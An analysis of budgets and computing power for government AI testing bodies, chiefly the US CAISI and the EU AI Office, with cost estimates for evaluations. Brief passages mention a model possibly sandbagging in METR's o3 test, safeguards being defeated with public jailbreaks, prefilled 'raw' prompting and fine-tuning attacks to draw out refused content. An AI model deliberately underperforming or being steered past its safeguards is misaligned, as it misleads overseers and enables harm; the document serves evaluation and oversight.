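Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, lawmakers told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ. The rest pays for NIST's other AI work, so counting the full amount as CAISI's overstates the centre's budget by a factor of more than five. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its regular funding has not grown since fiscal 2024.

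The think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress, gives a figure of about $15 million in a 2026 proposal for expanding the centre. It adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

The loan had a narrower purpose than the regular funding. It was mainly for tools and methods to test models and their safeguards. IFP includes it because CAISI's current tasks cover the same work.

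Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. This ratio fits the $15 million figure for CAISI, since UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million but 8.8 times $10 million.

CAISI's budget may have since fallen back to $10 million a year, apart from any unspent part of the loan. In mid-November 2026 the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws normally keep spending close to the previous year's level. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have about $2 million for the 72 days the law covers.

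### What Congress might provide

The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Of this, $11 million is base funding and $16 million is for rapid tests of frontier models, tests of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are much better at hacking than their predecessors.

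The request has no effect until Congress passes a spending law. According to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*, the committee adopted its bill covering NIST by 32 votes to 28 and sent it to the full House on 15 May. The Senate committee released its draft in November. The two chambers still have to agree on a sum for CAISI.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As of July, the full House had not voted on it. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly spending bills if H.R.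 9363 became law.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman and its leading Democrat both supported more money. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said the need would be "closer to $100 million a year". The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources but did not endorse a figure. Obernolte is also preparing a wider AI bill that would combine legal status for CAISI with limits on state AI laws, which could tie the centre's future to a more divisive question.

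The administration could also move money within the Commerce Department. According to IFP, NIST has considerable discretion over about 70% of its main research account of roughly $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $84 million IFP recommends would take about a tenth of that flexible money, at the expense of NIST's other research. Other federal agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them, though IFP considers this only a stopgap.

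### An allowance of 8% for compute

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. The smaller would cost $26 million a year, run basic tests and set basic standards. The larger would cost $84 million and do everything the administration asked of CAISI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP consulted people at leading testing organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including UK AISI.

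The cost model starts with staff. It takes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by about 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives roughly $350,000 a person. It then adds 10% for overhead. Contracts and grants cost another 10% of this base, and compute costs 8%. The proposal does not state the compute budget in dollars, but it follows from the percentages:

total = base × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

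compute = 0.08 × base = (0.08 ÷ 1.18) × total ≈ 6.8% of the total

The $26 million version therefore has a base of $22.0 million and spends about $1.8 million on compute. The $84 million version has a base of $71.2 million and spends about $5.7 million.

The costs IFP lists for each kind of work give a slightly lower figure. Its four areas of work add up to $52 million, and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, bring this to between $57 million and $61 million. Adding 10% for overhead gives a base of $63 million to $67 million. Compute would then cost $5.0 million to $5.3 million, and the whole centre $74 million to $79 million rather than $84 million. The support-staff ratio may leave out some of the leadership, which would explain the difference. In either case, the compute budget is a little over $5 million.

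The number of chips this money would rent depends on the price. Maiwald and colleagues used $4 an hour for an H100 in their study of protein models. The table shows results at that price and at the $3 assumed in earlier sections, and applies IFP's proportions to the other budgets that Congress has provided or discussed.

| Annual budget | Compute | GPU-hours at $4 | Chips all year at $4 | Chips all year at $3 |
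|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | $0.7 million | 170,000 | 19 | 26 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | $1.0 million | 254,000 | 29 | 39 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | $1.4 million | 339,000 | 39 | 52 |
| $26 million (smaller IFP version) | $1.8 million | 441,000 | 50 | 67 |
| $84 million (larger IFP version) | $5.7 million | 1.4 million | 163 | 217 |
| $100 million (Obernolte) | $6.8 million | 1.7 million | 193 | 258 |

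The smaller IFP version could rent about as many chips as 1% of Isambard-AI contains, and the larger version the equivalent of 3% or 4%. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory for the Commerce Department, outside the civil service. It estimates that testing and experimenting on existing models would require "millions of dollars a year in compute", depending on the size of the effort, which is similar in scale to the IFP versions.

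Any of these budgets would cover fine-tuning attacks. A single attack on Kimi K3 takes 264 GPU-hours, which costs about $1,100 at $4 per GPU-hour. Research that trains models from scratch is much harder to afford. Training the 72 models in the data-poisoning study would cost about $700,000, which is 40% of the compute budget in the $26 million version and slightly more than the whole compute budget in the $10 million version.

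### Whether 8% covers current tests

IFP bases compute on staff size, at $30,800 per employee. Its model has about 57 employees in the smaller version and 185 in the larger one. But a small centre needs as many tokens as a large one to test the same AI model.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), or about 16 a year since the centre was founded in November 2023. The next table estimates the cost of testing 16 models a year with the two tests priced earlier, the 78 hacking tasks and the 20 week-long tasks.

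| Tests on each of 16 models | Total a year | Share of $1.8 million | Share of $5.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at $10 a run | $125,000 | 7% | 2% |
| Hacking tasks at $60 a run | $749,000 | 42% | 13% |
| The same, plus week-long tasks at $1.20 per million tokens | $2.7 million | 151% | 47% |
| The same, plus week-long tasks at $5 per million tokens | $8.7 million | 496% | 154% |

An 8% allowance covers hacking tests at UK AISI's current limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. With week-long tasks that use up to a billion tokens, the smaller centre runs out of money at either price, and the larger one does at the higher price. The larger centre would have to spend about 12% of its base on compute to pay for everything in the last row, and the smaller one about 40%.

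These totals could be too high. If week-long tasks needed 50 million tokens, as the power law from UK AISI's data suggests, they would add only $96,000 a year at the lower price. CAISI could also run the longest tasks on only a few of the most capable models, and some developers may not charge it for tokens. But the estimate leaves out tests of biology, software and other subjects, and all fine-tuning and research.

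The percentage will probably become less adequate over time. IFP expects a set of tests to run for many years before it needs major updates. This seems optimistic, since models have already become too capable for some of UK AISI's hacking tasks. If the cost of testing the best models tripled in a year, which is the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found, the hacking tests alone would cost $2.2 million, more than the smaller centre's whole compute budget.

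### The search for a hosting firm

On 24 February 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, a notice to find firms that could run open-weight models for the centre. NIST wrote that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services" to do the testing that the AI Action Plan assigns to it.

NIST wanted a service that could expand rapidly with use, so that CAISI would not have to reserve all its capacity in advance. It did not specify a number of chips or tokens. The firm would have to offer many models and add new ones within a few business days of their release. It could not keep any data from the tests, and it had to check that each model ran correctly. A badly configured model can score lower than it should, and the tester may mistake this for a lack of ability.

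The first version of the notice described a service for running models, which would not by itself have allowed fine-tuning. On 10 March NIST published a revised version that added direct access to the chips for any kind of work, so CAISI could retrain a model or study its weights. NIST also asked for "raw" prompting, which means sending text to a model without the usual formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. A tester can then, for example, write the beginning of the model's answer and see whether the model continues with something it would normally refuse to write.

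The revised notice also required the firm to keep all machines and data in the United States and to meet federal security standards for sensitive but unclassified information. These rules would allow CAISI to use confidential test questions on the service, but not classified ones.

NIST planned to ask for price quotations by the end of March and to award a contract by the end of June. It does not seem to have announced an award. The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything. NIST also asked firms which existing government contracts it could order through, so it might have made a purchase without a separate public competition.

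The notice suggests that CAISI had no machines of its own that could run the biggest open-weight models at short notice, though it may own some chips for smaller jobs. Renting also makes sense on such a small budget. Sixteen chips, roughly the minimum for running Kimi K3, would cost about $560,000 for a year at $4 per chip per hour, which is more than four-fifths of the compute budget estimated for a $10 million centre. Renting them for two weeks costs about $21,500.

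### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so it did not have to send its private test questions to DeepSeek. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own published tests and got the same result.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose all nine in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks to suit a conclusion. Two of the benchmarks used non-public questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

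DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap was largest on tests missing from DeepSeek's report:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
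| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

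p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted ability to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

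CAISI's estimate of eight months, which covers all five subjects, is somewhat longer than UK AISI's four to seven months for hacking alone.

CAISI did not state the cost of the evaluation or the number of chips it used, but the cost was probably modest. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. At $4 per chip-hour, renting one such server for all of April would cost about $23,000. Ten would cost about $230,000, roughly a third of the yearly compute budget estimated for a $10 million centre.

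The evaluation was cheap partly because its token budgets were small. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens for each hacking or PortBench task, and half a million for each task on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Some tokens count for more than others under this weighting, so the limits are hard to compare with UK AISI's 50 million. If text the model had already processed counted a tenth as much as new text, which is how OpenAI prices it for GPT-5.4 mini, the one-million limit would allow at most about 10 million unweighted tokens of such text. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of its token budgets.

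At DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, one attempt at each of the 285 hacking challenges would cost roughly $1,000 if every attempt used its full budget. CAISI still tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of these challenges and estimated the rest of the score statistically, without saying why.

Small token budgets are less of a problem for comparing models than for finding the most they can do, since all the models worked under the same limits. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so larger budgets might have shown the best American models further ahead in hacking. The published evaluation also describes no fine-tuning attack, although CAISI had the weights, so it gives no evidence of what the model could do if someone retrained it for hacking.

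### Machines elsewhere in government

The federal government has far more computing power than CAISI could rent. CAISI has formal agreements with several outside bodies, but the public ones mostly cover methods, expertise and access to models. Under agreements announced in May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test their models before and after release, including in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

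A classified test needs a secure machine that can run the model, or a secure connection to one. Edwards does not report who would supply either. The taskforce's members come from agencies that handle classified information, so it could help CAISI find a secure machine, but its known role is to provide experts. IFP likewise expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, mainly for their expertise.

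NIST lists two more agreements. The first is with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and the agreement supports the testing of AI models that agencies may buy. The second is with the non-profit OpenMined, to research ways of testing AI systems while keeping data confidential. These methods might eventually let CAISI use secret test questions on a machine it does not control. Neither agreement is known to include compute.

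CAISI might get time on an Energy Department supercomputer, though the large AI programmes at the department's national laboratories mostly serve scientific research. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants to build a centre with 100,000 GPUs and in July 2026 asked outside organisations how they might use it, pay for part of it or reserve capacity. A 0.2% share would be 200 chips, about as many as the $84 million version of CAISI could rent all year at $3 an hour. But the laboratory still has to find private investors for a first phase that will cost at least $6 billion, and CAISI has no announced role in the project.

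The centre would be part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in compute credits and software to the programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. One percent of the total would be $24 million, more than CAISI's whole budget. The credits are for more than 15 agencies working on scientific problems, and the White House did not say how it would divide the credits among them. CAISI cannot count on a share, because testing the donors' own models is a different purpose.

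The National AI Research Resource is the closest American equivalent to Britain's AIRR. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 and has since supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. More than 25 companies and other private partners contribute to it. It serves researchers and students, but there is no sign of a dedicated track for CAISI like the one UK AISI has. It could still help CAISI indirectly if university teams use it to develop test methods that CAISI then adopts. In September 2026 it was still a pilot, although the House science committee had voted 29 to 0 in June for a bill to make it permanent.

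The Pentagon may one day have the largest supply of machines for classified tests. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure there, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The request is part of a separate package that Congress has not passed, and the published plans do not give CAISI access to the machines. With access, CAISI would probably still have to compete with military users for time, and tests before a model's release cannot wait long.

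## The EU AI Office and other national institutes

The EU AI Office has a legal power that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order developers to give its testers access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), and developers that refuse risk a fine. But the law does not give the Office any chips. In August 2026 its two enforcement units had 71 people, and it had a programme of outside contracts worth about €9 million, only part of which can be spent on compute.

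### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives some powers to the AI Office and others to the European Commission as a whole, but largely the same people exercise them. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can check whether the model's developer, which the Act calls the provider, is obeying the rules, but only if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are very large-scale dangers such as help with chemical weapons or major cyberattacks. The scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.

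In both cases the Office first consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may also talk to the provider about its own tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for missing it. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, fines for breaches other than prohibited practices can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

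The Office saves compute by starting with documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement. A regulator that can demand a developer's test results can retest only the results it doubts, whereas an institute without that power may have to run many more tests to learn as much.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until a year later. Until then it, too, depended on companies to offer access to their models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology,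 told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, from August.

### A minimum speed for the provider's machines

Detailed rules followed in July 2026 with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the provider gives its own employees, as long as it suits the evaluation's purpose. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

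Under one clause, the Commission may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much text it processes in a given time). The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. In effect, the Commission can order a provider to set aside enough of its own chips for the test.

The set of 78 hacking tasks described earlier shows why throughput matters. It takes 780 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. If, as in the earlier example, a twentieth of the tokens are new text and the model writes 100 a second, an attempt that reaches the limit takes about seven hours:

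50 million ÷ 20 ÷ 100 = 25,000 seconds

If every attempt reached the limit and the provider allowed only one at a time, the test would take more than seven months. To finish in two weeks, the Office would need to run 16 attempts at once. It could write that number into its order, whereas an institute that tests by agreement would have to negotiate for it.

Industry objected to the breadth of these powers when the Commission published a draft in March. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access "unlimited" and wanted API access to be the preferred method. It argued that wider access could expose trade secrets and that any access should be a last resort. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) defended the wider access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns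 on AI risks. He cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3, in which METR could not rule out that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Testers who see only a model's answers have little chance of noticing this.

The final regulation keeps access to weights and hosting machines, along with a disputed power to make the provider switch off logging, the automatic record of what the testers do. Uuk supported this power because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs to detect intruders, and that switching them off could conflict with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. The final text limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Testers using the provider's machines may still find it hard to confirm that every log is off.

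### Who can run the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary public procurement.

According to Virkkunen's reply, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Many of the others work on tasks such as promoting AI in Europe. Politis reports 71 staff in the two units that enforce the AI Act, one for regulation and compliance and the other for safety.

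The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts to these units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111 people if nobody left. The posts depend on budgets that the EU had not yet agreed. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists building tests and running them on models among the technical recruits' tasks. One job profile is for specialists in AI chips and the infrastructure for training and inference. The Office therefore plans to do some testing itself, though the recruits will also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Contracts start at one year and can run for up to six.

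Recruitment has been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Some recruits were experienced, including one from UK AISI. Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, has since become the lead scientific adviser.

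The scientific panel adds 60 experts, who advise the Office alongside their other work. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, provide for payment when the Office asks experts to carry out a task. That payment covers their time, but testing a large model also requires compute.

Experts must be independent of the companies they test. The Commission has to consider any staff, ownership or resources an expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk also wanted the rules to cover computing access, since a research group that relies on a company's chips may hesitate to criticise it. The final text does not mention computing access, though "resources" could include it. It does require each expert to declare their interests, as Uuk had asked.

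### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9.08 million, split across six contracts. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

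Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The contractors hold workshops on how harm could occur, adapt public tests and develop new ones that only the Commission can use. They also carry out complex evaluations on request, such as attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

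A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the first lot. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the organisation promises to assess frontier models over three years. Five other organisations are taking part, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* that it will work on the risks to society.

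The sixth lot is the most closely related to compute. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists it as covering software and methods for testing agents, together with "Cloud infrastructure support". The notice does not give a number of chips or GPU-hours, so the amount of compute has to be estimated from the funding.

If the six lots were equal and each lasted three years, the sixth would be worth about €500,000 a year:

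€9.08 million ÷ 6 ÷ 3 = €504,000

At an assumed €3 per GPU-hour, this would rent 168,000 GPU-hours a year, or 19 chips in constant use. That is almost the same as the compute estimated earlier for CAISI on a $10 million budget. Running the 78 hacking tasks once on an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3 takes up to 11,300 GPU-hours, so this would be enough for about 15 runs a year. The lot also has to pay for software and methods, and if only a fifth of the money went on chips, it would be enough for three runs a year.

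Tests with very long tasks would be much harder to afford. Running the 20 week-long tasks on one model could cost $500,000 in tokens at the higher of the two prices used earlier, which is most of the sixth lot's budget for a year. These figures cover only one programme and may understate what the Office can spend, because the other lots may include some compute and the Commission can sign further contracts.

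### EuroHPC supercomputers

The EU also has public supercomputers, which it finances with European countries and private members through a partnership called the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC's AI Factories are centres that help researchers and companies use these machines for AI. Much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, are at an early stage. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited groups of organisations to bid to set them up (*Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

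Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation entitles the AI Office to time on any of these machines. Both texts place duties on the companies that provide AI models, not on supercomputer operators. The Office would therefore have to get an allocation under EuroHPC's own rules or make a separate agreement. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, could lend experts or equipment, but neither text gives it a role in evaluations.

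A share of a EuroHPC machine would suit fine-tuning attacks and independent research, for the same reasons that Isambard-AI suits them in Britain. It would be less useful for an urgent evaluation if the Office had to wait behind scientific users. A standing allocation would avoid the wait, but some of it might sit unused between evaluations.

### One closed model and three possible machines

Suppose the scientific panel warns that a closed model the size of Kimi K3 may be unusually good at hacking. The provider's documents do not show whether this is true, so the Office wants to run the 78 hacking tasks within two weeks and then retrain the model to measure any abilities its safeguards suppress. The Office can run the test on the provider's machines, in a contractor's cloud account or on a public supercomputer.

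| Where the test runs | What the provider hands over | Compute for the hacking tasks | Retraining every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's machines | Access over the network or on site | $46,800 to $195,000, if the provider charges for tokens | Possible if the order covers it and the provider has chips free |
| Contractor's cloud account | A copy of the weights, and the software to run them | About $65,000 to rent 48 chips for two weeks | Needs at least 467 connected chips, which are hard to rent briefly |
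| Public supercomputer | The same | About 16,000 GPU-hours of a shared machine | Practical if the operator makes 467 chips available at once |

The first row assumes that every attempt uses all its tokens, at $1.20 to $5 per million. The second assumes $4 per GPU-hour and three copies of the model on 16 chips each, which would finish the test in about ten days and leave a few days for setup.

The provider's machines are the easiest choice for the hacking tasks because the model already works there and the Commission can demand enough throughput. But the Commission's private test questions would pass through the provider's systems, so the Office would have to rely on the provider to follow the order to switch off logging.

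Moving the model is much harder. The regulation lets the Commission request access to weights but does not specify whether testers may take a copy away. A provider could argue that testers can examine the weights well enough on its own site, so a copy elsewhere would be disproportionate. The weights of a leading model are extremely valuable, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. CCIA Europe wanted strict security rules for everyone who handles such material. The final regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security measures before appointing them, and requires the expert to maintain those measures afterwards.

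A copy might also be hard to run. Developers often write their own software for their models and adapt it to particular chips, some of which they design themselves. The Office can ask for the source code, but a contractor could still spend much of the two weeks getting the model to work properly on rented machines.

The regulation requires a provider to give access of a certain quality but leaves open who pays for the computing. A provider could accept the order and still charge its normal prices. The Commission could answer that a large bill is one of the "other constraints" that the regulation forbids if they seriously hinder an evaluation. Neither argument is obviously right. The sums are small for a leading developer but large for the Office. A bill of $195,000 would be about a third of the sixth lot's estimated annual funding.

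If the test runs in the cloud, the contractor pays the cloud firm and recovers the cost from the Commission through its contract. If it runs on a supercomputer, the Office might pay nothing, but other users would lose that computing time.

Uuk recommended that evaluations of risky models last longer, and that testers get a version of the model without its safeguards as well as the normal one. The final text sets no minimum length and does not mention versions without safeguards, so the Commission also decides these two matters case by case. The omission of such versions may matter little in practice, because a developer's employees normally have them and the Commission can ask for the same access as employees.

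In this case the Office would probably do best to run both parts on the provider's machines, under an order that sets the throughput, restricts logging and gives its testers direct access to the weights. CCIA Europe proposed something similar, "controlled evaluation environments" that protect confidential tests without switching off the logs. Moving the weights would be worthwhile mainly if the Office suspected the provider of interfering with the test. The Office would then need a secure machine of the right size at short notice, and the €9 million tender is a small budget for that.

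### National authorities in the EU

Under the AI Act, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, AI systems made by the same company as the model they use, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other AI systems.

These authorities usually need less compute because they check a finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications, for a particular use. They could still be short of money and staff. In 2025 Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies. His remark, reported by Bloomberg Law and cited by the Future of Life Institute, was about enforcement in general rather than compute.

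The Commission has planned shared testing facilities to help them. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* reproduces a 2024 call for a first trial. The trial was to produce test procedures and tools, training material for the authorities, and advice on setting up permanent facilities. If these facilities eventually have their own machines, several countries could share equipment that each would use only occasionally.

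### Joint tests with other institutes

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia have also set up AI safety institutes, and an international network connects many of the world's institutes. Joint tests could save smaller institutes money, but the saving depends on how the partners divide the work.

Suppose a full run of the 78 hacking tasks costs $46,800 and three institutes want the results. If each runs a third of the tasks, each pays $15,600. If all three run the whole set to see whether they get the same result, they spend $140,400 in total, but they may catch errors such as a badly configured model or a token budget that is too small. Either way, the institutes need to use the same tasks, settings and scoring method, but they don't need to share chips.

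Institutes that jointly test an open-weight model can each run it on whatever machines they have, as UK AISI and CAISI could when they tested Kimi K3. With a closed model, all the partners usually depend on the developer's permission and machines, as the British and American institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Uuk cites their report as evidence that a thorough evaluation takes time. More partners can divide the tasks of testing a closed model, but they can't increase the available compute unless the developer raises its limits.

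Contractors also carry methods from one government to another. SecureBio won a contract from CAISI for tests of biological risks before it joined FAR.AI's group in Europe (SecureBio, 2026). Both governments gain from SecureBio's expertise, but each still has to find the compute to run the tests it develops.

Including a foreign institute in an evaluation under Article 92 would be harder. The Commission would have to appoint it as an independent expert, and the institute would have to keep what it learned confidential, perhaps even from its own government. The Commission must also consider an expert's contracts with providers, so an institute's agreements with developers could make it less suitable. UK AISI, for example, gets access to closed models for testing through such agreements.

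## Access supplied by developers compared with public machines

UK AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements, usually on machines that the developer runs. The institutes get early access to the newest models and need few AI chips of their own, but a developer can withhold a model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A supercomputer would not have made testing possible, because the institute did not have the model's weights.

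### What developers supply

An institute can buy API access to a released model like any other customer, but the public version refuses many dangerous requests, so capability tests usually require more than public access. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). UK AISI can switch off some developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses of a model.

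Developers also donate model credits, sell fine-tuning as a service and, more recently, invite evaluators to work inside the company. The table compares these arrangements with running an open-weight model on a public supercomputer.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machine | Who pays | Who can see the tests | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access to a released model | Developer or cloud firm | Institute | Developer, unless it agrees not to keep records | Developer |
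| Early version, or one with reduced safeguards | Usually the developer | Often undisclosed | Developer, with the same exception | Developer, sometimes at its government's request |
| Model credits | Developer or cloud firm | Developer, up to a fixed sum | Developer, with the same exception | Developer, and the credits run out |
| Fine-tuning service | Developer | Usually the institute | Developer, including the training examples | Developer |
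| Place inside the company | Developer | Developer or an outside funder | Developer's staff, if they observe the work | Developer |
| Open-weight model on a public supercomputer | Public operator | Taxpayers | Institute, and possibly the operator | Operator or government |

How much testers can see of the model also varies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its scores for possible next words. White-box access covers the weights, the design, the training data and the developer's own documents. API access is normally black-box. Evaluators inside a company could have white-box access without the weights leaving the building.

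### Testing by agreement since 2024

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute then ran two joint tests with its British counterpart. AISI published the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and those for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

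In the Claude test, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software tools, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. In most cases, testers got past its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules.

The o1 results are harder to interpret because, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported, the model had several problems with reliability and tool use. A model that can't use the testers' software properly may score below its real ability, and fixing the problem takes time. It is unclear how long the institutes had access to either model.

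Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from the British institute, which had tested 22 models by then. The institute published its other results without naming the models. By the end of 2025, it had assessed 30 models, according to Hurel and colleagues.

The testing has nonetheless led developers to fix faults. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reported that both companies had described specific security improvements resulting from the two institutes' work. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says the developers provided "deep system access" for this work. Developers therefore have a reason to keep these agreements, which give them free expert help.

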